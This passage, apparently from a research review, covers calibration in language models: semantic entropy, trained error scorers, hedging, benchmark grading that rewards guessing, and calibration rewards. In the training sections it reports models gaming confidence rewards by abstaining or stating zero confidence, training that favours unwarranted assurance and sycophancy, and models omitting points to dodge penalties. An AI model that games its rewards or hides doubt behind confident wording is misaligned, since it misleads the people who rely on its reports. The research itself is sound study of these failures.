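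*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) suggests that frontier models' confidence still tracks their errors poorly on at least some tasks. The study tested six models on a narrow question of authorship. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so a confidence score was a better guide to which model had given it than to whether the answer was right.

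A model's confidence may track its errors poorly partly because its rating of an answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user, whether the answers were right or wrong. Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with other answers, without mentioning a source. Stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it favoured the model's own wrong answers.

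That seems to conflict with an AUROC of 0.702 on the same models' own guesses. One explanation is that stated confidence mostly reflects how hard the question looks. A model could then give lower confidence on obscure questions, where it makes more errors, without being able to tell which of two answers to the same question is right. A reviewer could still use its confidence to choose which topics to check first, but it would not be a reliable check on a particular answer.

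### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. Semantic entropy measures this variation. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar developed it in 2023 and, with Jannik Kossen, presented it in the *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

To compute it, a researcher first asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the answers to differ. Next, she groups the answers by meaning. A smaller language model usually does this by testing whether each of two answers implies the other, so "two years" and "24 months" end up together. She then calculates

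semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. A more detailed version weights the answers by their token probabilities. The entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing and log n if all n answers differ.

The lawyer's limitation problem shows how this works. Suppose that the 20 repeated answers to each part of her question fall into these groups:

| Question | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | The model's original claim |
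|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the period? | 19, 1 | 0.20 | True |
| When does it start? | 18, 2 | 0.33 | False |
| Which case confirmed this? | 6, 5 and nine groups of 1 | 2.06 | False: no such case |

The invented case stands out, since the maximum for 20 answers is about 3.00. The wrong starting date looks almost as safe as the correct period.

Semantic entropy is calculated for each question, so all answers to a question get the same score. A simpler measure, answer consistency, scores each answer by the share of repetitions that agree with it. If nine out of ten answers are "two years" and one is "three", "two years" gets 0.9 and "three" gets 0.1. Answer consistency is more useful to someone reviewing a finished draft, because the draft might contain the less common answer.

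*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports results for nine models on SimpleQA. A measure based on semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.82, while the models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.84. The semantic entropy measure was only slightly better on average (about 0.73 against 0.68), but it was more consistent across models.

Müller and colleagues provide the best evidence on calibration in long answers. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions, repeating each prompt ten times. The average answer ran from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They tested answer consistency, stated confidence and two methods based on token probabilities on the same responses. Only answer consistency was well calibrated, and it remained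 so on problems that took many steps.

This is encouraging for scientists, but each of these long answers ended in one result that software could compare, such as a number or a verdict on an option. A literature review may make 80 claims, and another version of it may omit half of them or phrase them too differently to match. Checking each claim against ten other versions would also take 800 comparisons by a second model, and its mistakes would affect the score.

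*Pinocchio* reports a much worse result for agreement. On its hard benchmarks, several methods based on repeated answers were near chance at telling right answers from wrong ones for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and drawing more answers didn't help. The same software worked as expected on easy questions with short answers, so a simple bug is unlikely. A small model may fail hard problems in so many ways that its rare right answers get little more agreement than its wrong ones. Müller and colleagues also tested hard questions, but they used mostly larger models and measured calibration. Agreement therefore needs testing on the kind of work it will be used for.

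### A separate model that predicts errors

A developer can train a second model to predict whether an answer is right, instead of looking for confidence in the model that wrote it. *Pinocchio* trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The trained model reads a question, an answer and optionally the name of the model that wrote the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

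The scorer had an AUROC of 0.863 on 1,953 answers to questions outside its training data, compared with 0.610 for stated confidence. Some of this came from recognising hard questions. To remove that advantage, the researchers compared only answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. The AUROC was still 0.726. Adding or deleting words such as "maybe" in the answers changed the overall AUROC by less than 0.02, so the scorer wasn't simply counting hedges.

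The scorer also works on new models. Its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.86 for answers from Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and 0.804 for 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the scorer was trained. An outside scorer can therefore predict many of the newest models' errors, but these results don't measure whether those models express their own confidence better than older ones.

The researchers also ran a medical test with 1,006 answers, 454 of them wrong. The scorer put only 26 of the wrong answers in its highest tier, above 0.8, and 340 in its lowest, below 0.5. From the percentages in the paper, the full picture is roughly this:

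| Score | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 342 | 26 | 8% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 252 | 88 | 35% |
| Below 0.5 | 412 | 340 | 83% |

A reviewer who checked the 412 lowest-scored answers would find 340 errors, compared with about 186 in a random sample of the same size. Nearly all of the 25 lowest-scored answers were wrong. This is very good triage compared with the other signals. But about one in 13 answers in the highest tier was still wrong, which is far too many to leave that tier unchecked where an error could hurt a patient.

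But this was a simulation in which the researchers applied thresholds to benchmark answers without any physician review, and *Pinocchio* says that it is "not a clinical study". The questions came from five collections that include chemistry problems, general trivia and expert questions from many fields, so not all of them were medical.

The AUROC in this test was 0.898, but it was only between 0.63 and 0.77 when measured separately on held-out answers from each of the five collections. Mixing the collections probably explains much of the difference. Models got 88% of one collection right and 17% of another, so a scorer can do well on the mixture by giving low scores to every answer from the hard collection. The scorer's input normally includes the collection's name, so it could identify those answers. Within the easy collection, where a specialist would be looking for a few errors, the AUROC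 was 0.63. The five collections supplied only 478 held-out answers, so the test may also have included answers from the scorer's training data.

### Hedges in the wording

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* measures how much the wording alone helps a reviewer. It uses a small model, trained on human ratings of hedged sentences, to estimate how confident a sentence would sound to a reader. Models answered the SimpleQA questions twice, once with just the question and once with an added instruction to hedge when unsure.

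| AUROC on SimpleQA | Plain question | Told to hedge | Stated number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.474 | 0.562 | 0.734 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.527 | 0.750 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.731 |

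GPT-5's default wording was practically uniform in confidence on these questions. The confidence numbers it stated separated its right answers from its wrong ones reasonably well, but its prose conveyed little of that information, even when it was instructed to hedge. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges, by contrast, became very informative when it was instructed to hedge, while its stated numbers were no better than chance. A law office therefore can't rely on general advice about language models to choose the best signal, because one that works for one model may fail for another.

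In the table, a refusal to answer counts as zero confidence. This is reasonable because a refusal warns the reader, but it lets a model get a high AUROC by declining hard questions while sounding equally sure in every answer it gives. This may partly explain GPT-5-mini's good default score. Its default wording scored only 0.543 on NQ-Open, an easier set of questions.

*MetaFaith* tests whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that ordinary instructions to express uncertainty helped only a little. Methods that bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy sometimes made its wording a worse match for its internal confidence. Their remedy is to instruct the model to reflect on how sure it is before it writes. Another language model writes these instructions from advice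 about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

The instructions improved faithfulness by 61% in the best case and usually by less. Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers from a model simply asked to hedge. A reviewer can try such instructions with any model that follows directions, which only requires a longer prompt. But better faithfulness doesn't show that the model's internal confidence tracks errors in her field, so she would still have to check that.

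Liu and Cohan used 11 datasets to test whether a reviewer could instead learn what each hedge means in a particular model's writing. They measured the model's internal confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed, then averaged it across all the sentences containing each hedge. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

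Within one dataset, the prediction was fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.11 for GPT-5. The error rose to 0.26 when Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another. For most models, the same hedge also accompanied higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. A lawyer who learned what "probably" means in a model's contract summaries would therefore have to learn it again for its case law summaries.

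The hedges differed little in internal confidence, and their order varied across datasets. Liu and Cohan's rank correlation across datasets, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere, was 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.88 when the absence of a hedge was counted as one of the expressions. For most of the models, whether a sentence has a hedge is therefore a more stable clue to internal confidence than which hedge it has. A reviewer should probably treat "likely", "I think" and "possibly" as the same flag.

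Even a faithful hedge can leave the reader unsure what the doubt is about. Suppose a physician asks when to repeat a colonoscopy after removing a small polyp, and the model writes that the guideline "may support" a five-year interval. The hedge could mean that the guideline might not give that interval, or that it clearly recommends five years but grades the evidence as weak.

The certainty of these two claims can differ. A model could correctly assign a 99% probability to the claim that the guideline recommends five years, even though the best available studies leave it quite uncertain whether five years is better than seven. If the model sounds confident throughout, the physician may take a weakly supported recommendation for an established fact, but if it hedges because the evidence is weak, she may waste time looking up a sentence that it quoted correctly. It would help her more if the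 model stated firmly that the guideline recommends five years and added that the evidence is weak. She could then check the first claim by opening the guideline and the second by reading its evidence grades.

Researchers who test confidence also have to separate the claim that a guideline recommends a treatment from the claim that the treatment works. If the answer key follows the guideline, a model that repeats the guideline with full confidence gets a perfect score, however poor the underlying studies are. Its calibration on such a test shows how well it knows the guideline, but not how likely the treatment is to work.

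### Errors that a model makes consistently

Now suppose that the medical society changed the interval from three years to five after most of the articles in the model's training text had appeared. The model answers "three years" every time, with high token probabilities, and gives its confidence as 95% when asked. If its wording faithfully reflects that confidence, the answer has no hedge. All four signals fail to reveal the error because they come from the same model, which learned the outdated interval.

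Müller and colleagues list such repeated errors among the conditions that can undermine answer consistency, though they saw no sign that these errors distorted their overall results. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of how likely the model is to give that answer, not of whether the answer is correct. If the model says "three years" with a probability of 0.95, ten answers will all agree about 60% of the time, and in a sample of a thousand, very close to 95% will say "three years".

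Even a well-calibrated model makes confident errors. About 5% of the claims it gives 95% confidence will be false, and a reviewer can't tell from the confidence which ones they are.

A second model can catch some of these errors if its training text was different or more recent, or if it was trained on graded answers to recognize where other models tend to go wrong. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share an outdated fact, and their agreement would only make the reader more confident in it. *Pinocchio*'s scorer was trained on graded answers, but it still gave 26 wrong answers a score above 0.8. Grading answers for training also requires someone who knows the right ones, which is difficult in a field where the facts have just changed.

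The physician will find the error if she checks the current guideline, but the model's confidence gives her no reason to. If she uses that confidence to decide what to check first, this claim will be near the bottom of her list.

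## How training rewards assurance, and how it can reward accurate confidence

Language model training doesn't normally reward accurate confidence. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, and post-training mostly rewards answers that match an answer key or please a rater. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and that models then learn to present guesses as facts because of how the field grades them.

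### Why pretraining leaves errors

The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

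error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with their actual share of the training text.

If the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, every date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. The model therefore rejects all of them, including the right one, and gets the valid half of the test wrong. Here δ is zero, so its error rate in writing must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random date is wrong 364 times in 365, so the bound is almost exact.

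The 20% estimate for birthdays that appear once in the training text comes from combining the same reasoning with a result of Alan Turing's. The share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays people ask about will probably be missing from it.

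Invented citations fit this explanation less well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, notes that authors, journals and later papers all repeat a publication's details, so few of those details should appear only once. Models still often invent references, and the paper suggests this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

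Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could reduce its penalty by scaling some probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration and conclude that a model without errors must be badly calibrated. Calibration in this sense concerns how well the model imitates its training text. A model that answered every birthday question with "I don't know" would imitate that text poorly, since the text contains dates, but the confidence it stated in its other answers could still match its accuracy.

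Errors are unavoidable only for a model that has only been pretrained. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions it has stored and otherwise say that it doesn't know. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want to use it.

*Innovation* (2026) raises a conceptual problem with the 2024 framework that this work builds on. That framework defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 proof mostly avoids this problem because it separates valid statements from errors directly.

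### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

Post-training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but the usual tests give it no credit for that. They award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If the model's best guess at a case name has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

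Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for expressing uncertainty, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes more errors. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, yet Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

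The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), a model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering and 0 for declining. Answering pays if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A penalty of 1 therefore sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) The case name with a 30% chance would lose 0.4 points on average under the mildest of these penalties, so the model should decline.

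Several Indian entrance exams use penalties like this, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits the scoring rule to Chow, who worked on it decades before language models. Kalai and colleagues add to the rule by proposing that the question itself state the penalty, a format they call an open rubric, and that the field use this format in its main benchmarks. A separate hallucination test would have little effect if every prominent leaderboard still rewarded guessing.

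The paper tests this on SimpleQA with four frontier models from late 2025. It also tests a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they disagree. The paper gives scores with and without a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so the difference shows roughly how many answers were wrong.

| Per 100 questions, no rubric stated | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
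|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones from every model. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would leave it out. When scoring included a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

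Kalai and colleagues add that with open rubrics the check never lowered scores, even when errors carried no penalty. This is partly because they changed the check for that condition, telling the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. The result shows that a model can use the same extra work differently depending on the penalty for errors, if it is told what the penalty is.

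Benchmarks plausibly encourage guessing indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the argument that benchmarks don't directly cause hallucinations, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of a model's guessing this selection explains. The argument is more direct for reasoning models, because developers often use the right-or-wrong grade itself as the training reward.

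A threshold also works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a model with uncalibrated confidence isn't really abstaining below the threshold, however often it abstains. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Long documents are a bigger problem for expert review. Kalai and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains a single falsehood, though they say that degrees of error would be more natural. A brief with 60 claims will probably contain an error even if each claim has a 98% chance of being true, so a model that should answer only when it is more than 50% confident should refuse to write the brief. A lawyer would much prefer to get the brief with the one or two doubtful claims marked. To reward that,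 graders would have to score each claim separately.

### What post-training does to confidence

Training on right-or-wrong grades can ruin calibration even if every grade is correct. Suppose that on some kind of question, option B is right 70% of the time and option C the other 30%, and the model has no way to tell which questions are which. Pretraining's penalty is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.7. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the expected reward is

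0.7 × P(B) + 0.3 × P(C)

and this is highest when P(B) is 1. Choosing B every time is the best policy for accuracy, but the model's probabilities no longer show that it will be wrong on three questions in ten.

GPT-4 is an early example. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched it less well after reinforcement learning, as shown in two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report that Kalai and colleagues reprint. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found a related difference between two versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The pretrained version was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing.

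*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that post-training damages calibration even when it improves accuracy, because developers optimise what they measure and generally don't measure calibration. But pretrained models' reputation for good calibration comes mostly from their token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and the confidence they state can be very badly calibrated. In one of the experiments below, a pretrained model was right 40% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.53.

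The damage is at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) further trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning, in several ways on the same data. More reinforcement learning raised its accuracy but hardly changed its AUROC (0.809) and reduced its ECE only slightly, to 0.135. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers token by token, restored well-calibrated confidence, which makes sense because it uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining.

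Reinforcement learning from human feedback also encourages assurance, because its reward depends on what raters like. Suppose a rater compares a firm and a hedged version of an answer she can't check, and prefers the firm one 60% of the time whether or not the answer is true. Training on her choices would push the model equally towards firm wording for true and false claims, making its confidence uniform. Raters may also like answers that agree with them, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* links this kind of training to sycophancy.

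It is less clear how strongly people prefer assurance. The Purdue programmers' trust in polite, well-written wrong answers gives some support to the idea that they do, but the human judges in *MetaFaith* preferred faithful hedges to those of a model simply told to hedge. The judges may have objected more to pointless hedging than to hedging in general. If so, raters who could see which hedges were justified might reward those hedges.

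### A reward for the true probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward for reasoning models so that confidence counts too. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of that single answer.

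If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The squared gap between q and p can only lower the reward, so the model does best by stating q = p. Its best possible reward is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Here is what the model can expect for a case name with a 30% chance of being right:

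| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

If the model could find another case with a 50% chance of being right and say so, it could expect 0.25.

The Brier term isn't enough on its own. Without the point for a right answer, the model's expected score for the doubtful case name is at best −0.21. It could instead write something certain to be wrong, give it a confidence of 0, and score 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this happens in practice. When they trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with only the Brier term, its accuracy on the easy ones was 0.03%, compared with 95% under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

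The weight of the Brier term relative to the other term also matters. If the Brier term counts double, the best expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model gains by giving up on hard questions. On questions about a set of documents, some with key passages missing, doubling the weight cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. During training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

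Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, but a model trained with a penalty of 1 should give up when its chance of being right is below 50%. A lawyer might well prefer "Unknown" to a case name with a 30% chance of being real. However, the training can go much too far. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the same double weight cut accuracy from 53% to almost zero even on the easy questions.

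*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies a similar collapse when a model can decline to answer and loses points for errors. Common training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better ones. If every answer is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, and the comparison provides no training signal to make the model start answering again. The paper calls its results "the dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Its proposed fix resembles Damani and colleagues' reward, in which the model always answers and expresses its doubt as a number.

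The two proposals are closely related. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the penalty rule over many thresholds produces a reward for stated confidence. A stated confidence of c then counts as answering every version of the question whose threshold is below c and declining the rest. If each threshold t gets a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one loses

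∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = c²

*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses this reward. A developer can change the weights to suit the use. Some weights make the model lean towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence, but the model still earns the highest expected reward by stating the true probability. For a reviewer who would lose far more by skipping a false claim than by checking a true one, a slight lean towards underconfidence is probably safer.

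### What calibration training has achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from many questions, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

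| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

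The ordinary reward produced almost perfectly uniform confidence. The model's accuracy was 63% and its calibration error was 0.37, so it must have claimed to be nearly 100% sure of nearly everything. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 only because it got more answers right. On the other collections, where its accuracy barely rose, the error grew.

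Adding the confidence term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. Discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, improved less. An AUROC of 0.69 is useful for triage, but many false claims will still rank behind true ones in a reviewer's queue. The average token probability of the ordinary model's answers had a slightly higher AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.36 and its AUROC fell to 0.60 elsewhere.

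Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The newly trained model's error was just 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without making answers much longer.

Training on mathematics gave a more mixed result. The new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy, but the trained model's AUROC was 0.67, against 0.78 for a separate confidence model. The researchers matched 0.78 by first showing the model 500 written analyses of uncertainty, but that version's accuracy on unfamiliar subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the pretrained model's 47.8%.

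In further tests, Tan and colleagues used three models with up to about 4 billion parameters and found that well-designed rewards mostly kept the models about as accurate as ordinary training did. Models trained only for right answers were the most overconfident, and those trained with the combined reward were well calibrated on one set of mathematics problems. These tests all used small models and short, gradable answers, so they don't show that the method would work as well on a frontier model that writes legal briefs.

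Other successors change what the confidence refers to. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. The early estimate would help users decide whether to use the model for a task. But when the researchers trained both estimates at once, the early ones collapsed to a few values, because the other rewards varied much more and outweighed the training signal for them. The researchers now train the model in two stages.

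*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to questions with several possible answers. Tan and colleagues describe work by Luo and colleagues (2026) that rewards the model for separating right answers from wrong ones. This is closer to what reviewers need for triage, but the reward doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities, so a reviewer couldn't rely on them to decide when to stop checking.

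All these methods need someone or something to grade the answers, except the one in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025). It uses the model's own token probabilities as the reward, and it improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy. This makes it easy to apply in fields without answer keys. However, this reward would not correct a model that consistently assigns high probability to a false answer.

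### Training the words

A developer can also train a model's wording to reflect how likely its answer is to be right, which is called linguistic calibration. Damani and colleagues summarise an early method from 2022, in which Mielke and colleagues trained a separate probe to estimate that likelihood, then trained the model to write its response according to the estimate.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal took the reader into account in *LACIE* (2024) by training with two models. One, the speaker, answers questions, and the other, the listener, estimates from each answer how confident the speaker is. The speaker's reward depends on that estimate, so it learns to sound confident to the listener when its answer is right and unsure when it is wrong. Tan and colleagues note that the method also led models to abstain more when unsure.

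Such a reward could teach a model to hedge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a listener thinks the case is 80% likely to be real when the model asserts its name, and 30% likely when the model writes "possibly". Suppose the developer scores the listener's belief with the Brier score. If the case doesn't exist, hedging reduces the penalty from 0.64 to 0.09. If it does exist, hedging raises the penalty from 0.04 to 0.49. Hedging therefore lowers the expected penalty when the chance that the case is real is below 55%, so the reward favors hedging doubtful claims and asserting the others.

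Listener-based training depends on the simulated listener interpreting hedges as people do. Automatic ratings of assertiveness match human ones only roughly, so a model could learn phrases that the simulated listener accepts but that mean little to a lawyer. Later work on faithful expression reduces the need for answer keys, but it leaves confident errors unhedged, which listener-based training is at least meant to prevent.

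For long documents, the most promising idea is to grade every sentence. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method in which Zhang and colleagues have a model attach a confidence score to each sentence, then reward that score according to whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. This would give a reviewer something close to the claim-by-claim signal she needs. But the reward covers only calibration, so a model might improve its score by filling a draft with safe, obvious sentences. A developer would also have to reward useful content.

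### What it costs

The main drawback of the consistency check is that the model answers fewer questions. With the check, GPT-5 declined 44 of every 100 SimpleQA questions instead of 7, giving 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, which is surely true in medicine or law. Someone looking for pub quiz ideas may prefer to get more answers, even if more of them are wrong. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

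Abstention also doesn't make the remaining answers easier to check. GPT-5 still got 14 of its 56 remaining answers wrong, and a reviewer can't tell which ones from the fact that it chose to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore proposes that researchers report the abstention rate together with a proper score for the confidence of the answers the model gives. Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience and FACTS already account for abstention, but according to the paper, researchers who reward models for abstaining during training still mostly evaluate them with right-or-wrong tests.

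A refusal is also easier to handle in a quiz than in a legal draft, where a model may have learned to avoid penalties by leaving a point out. The draft then looks complete, and the lawyer has no false claim to catch. If the model instead writes "I could not find a case for this point", the lawyer knows what to research. Developers should therefore reward models for stating their doubts and not treat omitting the point as equally good.

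Users may find too many such admissions tiresome. Exact numbers can also sound absurd in ordinary prose, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a developer has to choose one threshold for everyone or let each office set its own. *I-CALM* (2026) studies the second approach by stating the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt to an already trained model. An office could try this without retraining, but the four frontier models scored poorly under high penalties, which suggests that it shouldn't expect a model to keep to a 90% threshold.

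Questions unfamiliar to the model are the most serious problem for specialists. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 on similar questions but 0.21 on other subjects. It could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers. A hospital that saw only the 0.03 figure would trust the model's confidence scores far too much.

Training on the specialist's own questions would help, but someone has to grade the answers, and Tan and colleagues warn that grading mistakes can affect the model's confidence. If the answer key predates the change in the colonoscopy guideline, calibration training will reward the model for confidently recommending the outdated three-year interval.

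## Showing uncertainty to the person who checks

A confidence signal that tracks errors is useful only if it changes what the reviewer does. In the brief with 60 citations, the model hedged 15, including 11 of the 14 it had invented. To benefit from the hedges, the partner must notice them, work out which claim each one covers, take each as seriously as the model's confidence warrants, and look up the case. If she manages each step 85% of the time, independently of the others, she will find about 5.7 of the 11 hedged invented cases on average. That is more than the 3.5 she could expect from 15 random lookups, but only about half of the 11 she could have found by following every hedge.

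### What readers get from an ordinary answer

An ordinary answer conveys very little of a model's internal confidence to readers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models, all old by now, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

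In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations. The table compares how well the models' token probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's token probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers' estimates | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance, although the models' own probabilities were fairly informative. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better, as far as the data can show.

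Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This may partly be because of how the researchers chose the questions. To get a spread of internal confidence, they included many questions that were hard for the models, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers used to better answers had no way of knowing that. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, because if readers overestimate all the answers in general, that doesn't change how they rank the answers.

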